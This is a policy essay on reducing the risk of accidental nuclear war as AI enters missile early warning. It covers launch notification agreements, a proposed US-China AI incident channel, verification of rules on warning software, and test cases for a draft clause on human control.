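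The 1988 agreement requires each side to give the date, the launch area and the area of impact, according to the text published by the U.S. Department of State. Neither side has to judge how dangerous an event is, which is probably one reason the agreement has lasted. A notice is valid for four days, and a state doesn't have to send another if it postpones the launch within that time or cancels it. For a submarine launch, the notice only has to identify a quarter of an ocean or a particular sea, so a navy can hide where its submarines are.

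In March 1980, American officers called a Threat Assessment Conference after the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles that came down in Kamchatka. Moscow could argue that the 1971 agreement did not require notice, because it had not fired the missiles towards the United States. The 1988 agreement added a requirement to give notice of every such launch, whatever its direction.

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to launch notices since 1988. Russia said it kept sending them after it stopped implementing New START in February 2023, and the State Department has confirmed that the notification agreement does not depend on that treaty. There is less evidence for 2026, mainly the fact that neither side has accused the other of stopping.

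In November 2024 Russia notified Washington before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The Kremlin said it sent the message 30 minutes before launch and was not obliged to do so for an intermediate-range missile. The notice gave American officers some reason to expect a launch that might otherwise have looked like the start of a more serious attack.

### A channel that reaches the right people

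The launch notices go through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the countries agreed to set up in 1987. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that American staff translate incoming messages immediately, at any hour, and that the two sides test the line every two hours.

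The centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its alert level and the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state used the risk reduction centre to notify Russia of the alert and say it was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, which went to the Russian foreign ministry but never reached the defence ministry. They think it would probably have reached its intended recipient if it had gone through the Russian centre.

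Judging by the American centre's message counts, states seem to use specific triggers far more than discretionary ones. Between 2017 and 2022 the centre exchanged nearly 13,000 messages under New START, which required notices of specified events and changes, and 26 under cyber agreements with Russia and European countries. There may have been few cyber incidents to report, but governments also have more freedom to decide that a suspicious event on a network doesn't deserve a message. The end of New START removed most of the routine traffic with Russia. The remaining traffic includes launch notices, an annual notice of one major bomber exercise, and the test messages.

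### The warning centre that never opened

The Norwegian rocket also led the two countries to consider sharing what their sensors detected. In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to reduce the danger of a launch based on a false warning. A memorandum between their governments in June 2000 set out plans for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to run it around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support.

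For each ballistic missile, the centre would have received the time and area of launch, the general class of missile, its direction, and where and when it would land. The first phase covered the two countries' own long-range missiles. Later phases added shorter-range missiles and more launches by other countries. A second memorandum, signed in December 2000, required notices before launches and within 48 hours afterwards.

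The memorandum needed a further agreement to put it into practice, and the talks stalled in 2001. The new Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the two sides disagreed about funding, liability and tax. Russia then refused to implement the December memorandum while the United States and NATO continued work on missile defence in Europe. Talks resumed under President Obama but ended after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones.

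Sharing warning data has worked briefly on a small scale. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched warning data together at an air force base in Colorado, in case the date change caused computer errors and false alarms.

Unlike a launch notice, a shared centre could help when there had been no launch. During the false alarm of 1983, an American data feed would have shown Soviet officers no launch. But they would have had good reason to distrust it, because an attacker would also send an empty feed. Data about third countries would be more believable, and comparing reports over several years would show each side how reliable the other's sensors were. It would also reveal which launches those sensors missed, which no military wants a rival to know.

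A drafter who revived the plan would have to keep the foreign feed out of the warning software, because a rival could change the model's score if the model used the rival's data as an input. Officers could see the feed on a separate display instead.

### China's selective approach

China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov presume that the China-Russia notices resemble the American-Russian ones, and suggest that Beijing and Moscow explain their formats to the other recognised nuclear powers. Neither government publishes the notices, so their renewal of the agreement is the best public evidence that both find it useful.

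China has resisted a formal agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. But it did notify "relevant countries", including the United States, before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, and Alberque and colleagues want the two governments to build on this. China also has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement in which more than 140 states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. Compliance has been uneven. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any, and the United States only began in 2010.

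### The US-China incident channel

The newest agreement of this type concerns AI in general. Before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents.

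The United States and China approved a dialogue and a communication channel at the summit. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing evidently kept "AI".

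The difference is harmless as long as both governments treat the terms as synonyms, but an official who read the American term literally could argue that it covers only extraordinarily capable systems. That would exclude a filter that discards missile tracks, even though its failure could be far more dangerous than that of a highly capable chatbot. Drafters could avoid this by describing what the software does, for instance "software that detects, classifies or reports a possible missile attack".

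Berkowitz also points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the notices would contain. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them.

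Bessent gave the only reported result on military AI from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. He said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is another promise of human control, but his account did not include a list of reportable incidents, a deadline or an office to contact, so there is still no public rule for when to use the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

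The choice of which office receives messages matters because Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier negotiated the channel, and neither runs a warning system. If a message about a false missile warning went to an economic ministry, it might take hours to reach the officers who needed it.

A military channel may suit such messages better. At the September summit, China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026). Officers from both countries then held the fourth meeting of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times (2026) describes an in-depth exchange about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation,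 but mentions no new procedure.

Unofficial talks have covered nuclear accidents in more depth. On 9 and 10 November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) took former American officials to Beijing for its third dialogue with Chinese experts on fail-safe reviews. They worked on principles for conducting the reviews and compared views on how AI might add to nuclear risks. The participants spoke for themselves and could not commit their governments, but they could draft a list of reportable failures before any official had to defend it.

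### Triggers for software that feeds a warning

A drafter could combine the subject of the 1971 agreement with the precision of the 1988 one. The trigger has to be rare enough for each notice to get attention. Warning crews dismiss far too many false tracks to report them all. Even a notice for every Missile Display Conference would have meant nearly five a week in NORAD's busiest known year, whereas Threat Assessment Conferences were rare. One possible clause would be:

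> If a party raises the readiness of its nuclear forces because of a warning, or calls a conference on whether it is under attack, and then finds that the warning was false, it shall notify the other party within one hour. Within 30 days it shall state whether the main cause was a sensor, software, a communications link, human error or outside interference.

This would cover the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and would also apply if forces moved before any conference began. The hour starts when officers dismiss the warning, because a government that still believes it is under attack will not report its doubts to the suspected attacker. The first notice doesn't have to identify the cause, so a government can't delay it by saying engineers are still investigating. Nobody has to decide whether the faulty program counts as AI.

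The table suggests four other triggers.

| Event | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A state stops relying on part of its warning system because it suspects an intrusion | Once it has isolated that part | The function affected and any change in the readiness of its forces |
| A state withdraws a warning model because of dangerous errors | Once a replacement is working | The general type of error and whether widely used software caused it |
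| A state plans to test a missile that flies unlike earlier ones | At least 24 hours before launch | Number of missiles, general class, direction, launch area and impact area |
| A state detects a launch that nobody announced | A question at once and a reply within five minutes | The number of missiles and where they will land |

Losing confidence in part of the warning system is a better trigger for notification than suspecting an intrusion, because it is a clearer and more dangerous event. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the State Department, think that even nuclear command systems should probably follow the cybersecurity rule of assuming that someone has already broken in. A state that followed this advice would always be suspicious, so suspicion alone can't be the trigger.

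The notice could be useful even if it goes to the government responsible for the intrusion. Spies who break into a warning network to collect information may not realise that the other side sees this as preparation for a first strike. A notice would give their government a chance to withdraw them before the misunderstanding got worse.

Withdrawing a model can matter to other states because it can change how a state behaves. If the Space Force used Northrop Grumman's filter and then switched it off, operators would face five times as many false tracks, assuming the filter worked as well as it did in its trial. Two rival countries might also use the same open-source library or commercial component and have the same fault. A government has a selfish reason to tell its rival about such a fault, since a false alarm in the rival's system could lead the rival to destroy that government's cities.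 But its intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the fault secret and exploit it.

Notice of unusual tests would help because a classifier trained on earlier flights may misclassify a new type. The 1988 agreement does not require a notice to state the number of missiles or their class. Including both would help officers compare the notice with what the sensors detect, and the plan for the Moscow centre already included the class.

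Officers who detect an unannounced launch have to ask about it and get an answer within the timeline of a real warning. In Blair's timeline, if they asked two minutes after launch, a reply within five minutes would arrive before the president's briefing. The reply "this is not an attack" would be of little use, because an attacker would send it too. "One missile, landing in Kamchatka" would be better, because radar crews could soon check it.

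An officer should approve each of these messages. In Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, players had more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines, so recipients might discount an automatic notice. Faulty software that raised a false alarm could just as easily send a false notice.

### How much a notice proves

An attacker could announce a test and then attack. Bayes' rule shows how much this possibility weakens a notice. Let h be the share of harmless launches that a state announces correctly, and let a be the share of attacks that it would disguise with a matching notice. When officers detect a launch:

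- a matching notice multiplies the odds of an attack by a ÷ h
- a missing notice multiplies them by (1 − a) ÷ (1 − h)

Suppose a state announces 90 per cent of its harmless launches and would disguise 1 per cent of its attacks with false notices. A matching notice then divides the odds of an attack by 90, while a missing notice multiplies them by 9.9. If officers put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent before checking for a notice, finding none raises it to about 9 per cent.

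If the state gave notice of 99 per cent of its harmless launches, a missing notice would raise the chance that a launch was an attack from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Better compliance makes a lost notice more alarming, so an agreement should require the receiving centre to confirm that each notice has reached its warning officers, and should let those officers ask about any launch that has no notice.

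A false launch notice works best as cover for a small attack. If a state announced one missile flying towards a test range but launched hundreds towards silos, radar would reveal the difference. But a single missile could destroy a capital or a command post. A notice should therefore never switch off an alarm or automatically lower a model's score. Officers should see it alongside the sensor data and check that the number, direction and timing match. Alberque and colleagues criticise the 2005 India-Pakistan launch agreement for allowing several launches in the same five-day window, which could make it easier to combine a test with a surprise attack.

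### Exposing a weakness

If a state gives notice that its warning system has failed, an enemy could learn when to strike. The proposed deadlines for reporting intrusions and withdrawn models therefore start only after the state has isolated the problem or installed a replacement. By then, the rival could no longer exploit that weakness. A state with no working backup would have to stay silent for longer, and this is a gap because that state's officers would be the most likely to make a mistake.

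Notices could also show hackers that an attack had worked, for example if they altered training data and then received a report of a false alarm caused by software. The categories in the 30-day report are deliberately broad for this reason. A government that suspected sabotage could ask for more time before stating the cause. It should still have to report the false alarm itself within the hour, because the rival may have seen the bombers move and needs to know why.

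The same notice can help a state that has frightened its rival by accident. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, the United States could have told Moscow which forces had moved and when they would return to normal. Soviet satellites and intelligence officers could then have checked some of this, which would have made it much more convincing than a bare assurance that the alert was a mistake.

### When nobody uses the line

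India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. It flew more than 100 kilometres through Pakistani airspace before crashing. The countries had hotlines for such emergencies, but India did not use them to alert Pakistan and publicly admitted the accident two days later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. The two countries' launch notification agreement covers only ballistic missiles. A rule requiring notification whenever any missile crosses the border would have removed India's excuse for not reporting the launch, though it could not have guaranteed that India would comply.

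The receiving side can also refuse to answer. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Gottemoeller and Zhukov observe that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages without constant supervision from above. A duty officer who needs a minister's permission to answer will miss a five-minute deadline.

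They propose making communication routine by having governments agree on the format in advance, so officials can send and receive notices without a new political decision each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also suggest a special crisis message that alerts the receiving government at once, and exercises to practise using it. Washington and Beijing could start by notifying each other of ordinary test launches and checking the line regularly, then add notices of software failures once both sides trusted the system.

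Keeping the agreement separate from larger disputes also helps. In May 1988, American and Soviet negotiators took launch notification out of the unfinished strategic arms treaty and signed it as a separate agreement. That agreement has outlasted both the treaty and New START, whereas the Moscow warning centre was drawn into the dispute over missile defence. Bessent says that competition over AI will not affect the new US-China understanding on military use. His claim would be more credible for the incident channel if the two militaries ran it under its own short text, with no link to the talks on chips and trade.

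## Checking that an agreed definition is being kept

Radar crews can check a launch notice within minutes by seeing whether the missile comes down in the announced area. A rival can't observe compliance with most of the other rules a drafter might want, such as showing officers each sensor's data separately. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that agreements to forgo AI in nuclear forces are unverifiable and that governments should not rely on them. He is probably right about a general ban on AI, but some narrower rules are easier to check.

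### Why counting worked for missiles

Cold War treaties mostly limited large objects. A missile silo stays in one place and looks like little else, so each side could count the other's from satellites. Where the objects were harder to tell apart, inspectors measured them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish their warheads. Any trained person could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because examining the inside of a neural network doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

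Software is also easy to change. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that inspectors would struggle to confirm that military equipment was consistently running a particular model. A command post could run the approved program during a visit and a different one the next day. Software is just as easy to copy. Inspectors who watched a crew destroy a missile would know it was gone, but if they watched someone delete a model, there might still be copies elsewhere.

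Researchers have tried to get round this by monitoring hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They think these could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI, though engineers have yet to build much of the technology.

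But their proposals cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and a filter for missile tracks probably needs a tiny fraction of that. Monitors might observe a company training a large language model, but they would not see an officer install a copy in a command post two years later. The layers of verification that rely on people don't depend on the number of chips, but an officer who described warning software to a foreign inspector would risk a long prison sentence.

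### Enough access to convince a rival

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model and several historical cases to explain why governments usually refuse to let their rivals examine everything. Its transparency requirement is that monitoring must be likely enough to expose cheating, and its security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

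A simplified version shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let G be what a government would gain by cheating, D what it would lose if its rival found out and ended the agreement, and p the chance of discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p > G/D

If D is four times G, p has to be above 25 per cent. More access raises p but also gives the inspectors more military information. If the inspected state can't safely allow enough access to raise p above 20 per cent, no deal will work, even though both sides would prefer one.

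Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces because that would have required inspections, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections. The INF negotiators solved the problem by agreeing on narrower access, with continuous monitoring at a production plant and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

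Inspection and secrecy conflict severely in early warning. An inspector who learned which tracks the software discards would also learn how to disguise a missile as one of them. A command post contains other secrets too, so even an honest government might refuse a visit. A rival can badly misread such a refusal, as Coe and Vaynman show in the case of Iraq. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because the inspections could have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons programmes, which Iraq had suspended by 1996.

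A government has less to gain from cheating on a warning rule than from hiding missiles. If it secretly let crews skip a review of the sensor data, it would save a few minutes but increase its own risk of starting a war by mistake. When the gain from cheating is small, a modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. This argument is weaker for a state with vulnerable silos, which might value those minutes highly.

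There is no formula for how much checking is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

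*AI Verification* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a stricter standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Spies could meet that standard for a battleship, but nobody could for a program that an operator can replace in minutes. A drafter would have to settle for making long-term cheating likely to be detected.

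### Six checks, from least to most intrusive

| Check | What it would show | What a rival would learn | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | The rule a government has accepted in public | Almost nothing new | Issue different orders in secret |
| Descriptions of procedures | Who reviews a warning, and in what order | Which steps to disrupt | Describe steps that crews skip |
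| Observed exercises | Whether officers can question and reject the software's output | How long a review takes | Use a specially rehearsed crew |
| Shared test standards | Which kinds of error each state tests for | Which failures worry it | Run the tests and ignore bad results |
| Results on jointly designed test cases | How well each system handles the same false alarms and real launches | Where the system is weak | Test a different model from the one in service |
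| Technical inspection | What is installed and what it connects to | Possibly how to deceive it | Prepare one machine for the visit and use another |

A government can easily publish its doctrine and procedures, or fake them, but a false statement has to stay consistent with budgets, contracts and what retired officers say. SciTec's announcement about its American warning software revealed more about machine learning than the Space Force's statement did. If Washington had promised to keep machine learning out of early warning, that announcement would have caused a diplomatic row. Rivals get less of this evidence from a country without a free press, so Beijing and Moscow could check an American description more easily than Washington could check theirs.

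Exercises would show more if the observers had some control over them. The host could set up a mock warning centre away from its real command posts and use invented missile data. The observers would choose when to introduce a false alarm and which of several types to use, so the host couldn't script the crew's response. They would see whether officers had separate sensor displays and whether anyone was willing to overrule the software, but not whether crews behaved the same way on an ordinary night shift.

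Jointly designed tests have a good precedent. Daley describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, which negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants an AI counterpart to work much faster. For early warning, each state could contribute recordings of space launches, sunlit clouds and equipment faults. A joint team would keep some cases secret until the day of the test, so that nobody could train a model on them. Each state would then run its own software on its own premises.

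Test results could still reveal secrets. *The GPT Dilemma* gives the example of a state withholding a result because the result shows that a model can detect a mobile nuclear launcher. Daley warns that rivals can store apparently harmless compliance data and analyse them later with better tools. States could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a system met an agreed minimum, since a "pass" reveals far less than 1,000 separate answers. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors recorded and kept.

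To show that it had tested the software it actually uses, a state could provide a cryptographic hash of the tested program. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later calculate the hash of the program in a command post and compare the two hashes without reading the program. They would have to trust the machine that made the calculation, and a match would not rule out different software on a second computer nearby.

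Technical inspection is most useful for rules about launching. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes "verification zones", parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. Inspectors would examine only these parts, to confirm that AI elsewhere in the system could not control them. This could support a rule that no software may send a launch order by itself. It would do much less for a rule on early warning, because a warning model influences a launch through what officers and leaders believe, and inspectors cannot trace that influence by examining the system. For early warning, I think exercises and pass-or-fail tests would give the most assurance relative to the secrets they reveal.

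### Three definitions that decide compliance

Two inspectors with full access to the same program could still disagree about whether it broke the rules. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which is collecting facts, from verification, which also requires judging how the facts fit the agreement's text. For early warning, that judgement would depend mainly on what the text means by "AI", "NC3" and "new system".

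**What counts as AI.** According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), lawmakers have to choose between defining AI by comparison with humans and defining it by technical features. Either can fail here:

- "Software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence." A government could reply that computers have identified missile launches for decades, so the task doesn't require human intelligence.
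- "Software that derives its rules from data." A contractor could train a model, convert its behaviour into a long list of fixed rules and install only the list.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends specifying the system, its function and the human role instead of treating AI as one thing. The phrase "software that detects, classifies or reports a possible missile attack" would suit the US-China incident channel. It specifies the function, but it doesn't cover a program that only sorts tracks and puts a real missile at the bottom of the list. Adding "or changes which tracks an officer sees" would cover that program.

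Canfil's work supports broad wording of this kind, provided its limits are clear. He separates general terms such as "software", which cover a wide category, from vague ones such as "advanced AI", whose edges are uncertain. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical warfare in about 350 words, and states kept applying it to new weapons for five decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to more than 200 pages, but its members had to amend it to cover the novichok nerve agents, and the amendment required the cooperation of the country that had invented them.

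He also ran an experiment in which 450 national security lawyers wrote opinions on whether a treaty covered an invented technology. He varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. General wording tended to produce agreement even when the technology was new and the client wanted a permissive answer. The lawyers were competing for prizes, and a government under threat may be less scrupulous. But the result is a reason to avoid both long lists of model types and adjectives like "responsible". Lin notes that an American-led declaration on military AI left each state to interpret that word.

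**Where NC3 ends.** Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, which is much narrower than the American definition. The boundary is becoming less clear, since the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. Three possible wordings show the difficulty:

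- "The NC3 systems that each party lists in the annex." A government could leave its most sensitive system off the list.
- "Any system that automatically sends data to a missile-warning centre." An analyst could retype the output, and the link would no longer be automatic.
- "Any software whose assessment of a possible missile attack reaches a warning team or a leader, directly or through a person." This follows the information and closes both loopholes, but it omits a model that predicts whether a rival is preparing for war.

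The last omission matters because NORAD once gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radars. But if the text covered every assessment of a rival's intentions, it would apply to most of a country's intelligence agencies, and no nuclear-armed state would sign it. A drafter may have to accept this gap and ask only that governments tell their own warning officers when a model has contributed to such an assessment.

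**When an update creates a new system.** A treaty could require a new test when an update changes the system's verdict on more than 1 per cent of the agreed cases. This would be more workable than requiring a test for "each new system" or for "any change to the software". Under the first wording, a government could avoid testing by keeping the old name and calling every change maintenance. The second would force a contractor that updates continuously to test continuously, and would delay urgent security fixes.

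Engineers could get round that rule by splitting a large change into small updates. With 1,000 test cases, ten updates that each changed nine verdicts could change as many as 90 without triggering a test. Comparing each version with the last one that passed a joint test, instead of with the previous version, would prevent this. A model could still behave differently on cases outside the test, so the joint team would need to replace some of the test cases regularly.

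A system can also change without an update. Someone might lower the detection threshold, connect a new sensor or move a maintenance program into a warning centre. The Federation of American Scientists calls the gradual move of a support tool into more sensitive work "function creep" and wants a new review and new tests whenever it happens. Changes to settings, inputs and uses should therefore also trigger retesting.

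### Whether an agreement can keep pace with AI

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Fujimoto and Benz add that the technology may have changed before negotiators finish. Perry World House considers such worries overstated because the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more, and they have to fit each new tool into their training, doctrine and routines.

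The public record gives each side some support. Northrop Grumman's track filter had good trial results by 2023, but there is still no public confirmation that it is in service. However, the Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy in January 2026 to bring AI into use faster. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the United States, Russia and China as each integrating AI into nuclear infrastructure "at speed".

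Part of the disagreement comes from treating installation and updating as the same thing. First getting machine learning into a warning squadron can take years, but once a contractor can deliver updates continuously, a better model might follow within days. Perry World House is therefore more convincing about the jobs software does than about the versions that do them. An agreement that regulates functions could last many years, while one that names model types or limits computing power could be out of date before it entered into force. Negotiators could put the functions in the main text and the test cases in an annex that experts revise every year, with the old annex staying in force if they can't agree.

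A slow military doesn't guarantee a timely agreement, though. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised 2026), Canfil argues that governments keep new technologies secret to stop rivals copying them, but the secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead. A leading state sees little reason to accept limits while it believes its lead is safe. By the time it discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal mainly to a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon.

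This argument is weaker for software that prevents false alarms, because Americans are safer if Russian officers make fewer mistakes. But the same software may also help a state launch on warning or aim its missile defences. Governments will want to protect their lead in these uses, so negotiators would do better to begin with tests of false alarms than with tests of how quickly a system tracks missiles.

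### Three or more parties

Two states that inspect each other need two sets of inspections. Three states need six, and all nine nuclear-armed states would need 72. More rivals would also see each demonstration. Russia might be willing to show American observers how its officers handle a false alarm but not want China to see it. It would probably show every observer only what it was willing to show the one it trusted least.

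More parties also mean more false accusations. Suppose a yearly check wrongly suggests a violation by an honest state 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is about 10 per cent with two honest states, 14 per cent with three and 37 per cent with nine. The text would need a way to resolve doubtful results, such as a second test, before a state could withdraw.

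Responding to a real violation is also harder with three parties. If Russia cheated and the United States withdrew from the agreement, China would also be free of its obligations to Washington. A clause could let the United States exclude Russian observers while continuing to admit Chinese ones. But the United States could not sensibly drop a rule on reviewing warnings only in Russia's case, because the same satellites and officers watch for missiles from both countries.

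Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would have access to each state's secrets but report only whether the state had complied. Every party would have to trust the monitor to be competent, impartial and discreet, and it would be an obvious target for spies. For early warning, a small joint office that kept the test cases and received only pass-or-fail results would be safer.

BASIC (2024), a British security think tank, expects future arms control among the major powers to be multilateral and asymmetric, with states accepting different obligations. Britain and France, whose submarines give them less reason to launch on warning, might only describe their procedures, while China, Russia and the United States might also take the joint tests. Exercises could remain bilateral, so China and the United States could begin observing each other's without waiting for Russia.

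## Testing a draft definition on four hard cases

The clause below combines the three forms of agreement. It is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> *Human control.* No party shall launch nuclear weapons in response to a warning of attack until trained officers have assessed data from two types of sensor and a human leader has then decided how to respond.
>
> *Risk.* No party shall use AI in early warning if this increases the risk that it will launch nuclear weapons by mistake.
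>
> *Consultation.* If a party detects an unexplained event that could lead to nuclear war, it shall immediately consult the party it believes responsible.

The draft definition is about as short as the texts governments have endorsed, so it specifies less than the detailed clauses in earlier sections. Four cases show where that causes problems.

### A confident alert from one type of sensor

Suppose two rivals have been exchanging threats for a week. At 03:10, a model that processes one side's infrared satellite data outputs a warning of four missiles coming from the other's territory, with a score of 0.98. The radars can't detect anything on that path for another five minutes.

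The human control paragraph forbids a launch triggered by the score alone, but it does not clearly require anyone to wait for the radars. The rival would read "assessed data from two types of sensor" to mean that both types must have detected the missiles. The alerted state could answer that an empty radar screen is also data, and that its officers looked at it. The text does not distinguish between a screen that is empty because the missiles are still below the horizon and one that is empty when they should already have appeared.

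Officers can tell them apart if they know what each sensor covers. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed graded the infrared and radar systems separately. A system was green if it covered at least 75 per cent of the threat area, red if it covered less than 25 per cent, and yellow in between. Even a green system could miss a quarter of the area, so a drafter should ask whether each system covers the missiles' actual path.

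A government might also count two satellites as two types of sensor. For its theatre warning system, the instruction called for two infrared satellites to view each area from different angles, which helps locate a missile in three dimensions. But both satellites detect heat, so one cause could produce false readings in both. The clause should require sensors that work on different physical principles.

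A worse flaw is that the consultation paragraph applies only to an "unexplained" event. Leaders who trusted a score of 0.98 could decide that an attack explained the event. If the model was overconfident, the state would then have no duty to consult when it most needed to. Any unannounced launch should trigger the duty, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

By 03:10 the risk paragraph can no longer help. It could have mattered when the state was deciding whether to install the model, but only if the tests covered crises. The state could truthfully say that the model reduced false alarms over a year, and its rival could still reply that officers trusted the model too much in a week like this one.

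Under the clause, the alerted state may disperse its bombers while it waits. This is probably right, since a ban would leave the bombers exposed, but the state should have to explain the move to its rival.

### An attack on a satellite with two jobs

Suppose the rivals are already fighting a conventional war, and one side's early-warning satellite stops sending data after a cyberattack or a laser strike. No sensor has detected a missile.

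James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, has written the best-known account of this danger. American warning satellites can also trigger defences against conventional missiles. China or Russia would therefore have strong reasons to attack American warning systems in a conventional war, according to Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, and even a limited attack could weaken the United States' ability to detect a nuclear one. He describes three ways in which attacks on shared systems could lead to escalation:

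- **Misinterpreted warning.** The United States takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, when the attacker only wanted its conventional missiles to get through.
- **The damage-limitation window.** American plans for a nuclear war include destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can do more harm, which requires good satellites and communications. Leaders who see these systems failing may fear that they must act now or lose the chance.
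- **Crisis instability.** A state that fears for its nuclear forces disperses its missiles or makes threats, and its rival takes this as a sign that nuclear use is near. Acton thinks this mainly concerns American attacks on Chinese or Russian systems.

Acton later added a preface to clarify the second of these. He does not believe the United States could disarm China or Russia, but he sees a danger that its leaders might not realise this.

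The victim of a cyber operation may mistake spying for sabotage. SIPRI suggests that a sophisticated AI-enabled cyberattack on a shared space system could lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

In their Atlantic Council paper *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject most of this reasoning. They argue that it depends on a "use it or lose it" dilemma that leaders rarely face. A government that fears for its nuclear forces can negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Launching a nuclear attack would invite the strike the government was trying to avoid. They found no case of entanglement leading to nuclear use in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan. They think entanglement can also be stabilising, because a rival must destroy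 more targets to disarm a state.

Shared systems are also not new. States put nuclear and conventional systems in the same places during the Cold War for various reasons, according to a paper published for Strategic Command by the research company NSI (2021).

This is a good answer to the claim that a frightened government would knowingly start a nuclear war. It is less convincing about misinterpreted warning, because leaders who believe a nuclear attack has begun do not think they are starting the war. Kroenig and Massa also concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly make an accident more likely. Two of their supporting facts are out of date. They wrote that no nuclear-armed state planned an automated response to a warning, but North Korea passed its law on automatic strikes the next year. They also wrote that China lacked robust early warning, but China has since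 improved its satellites.

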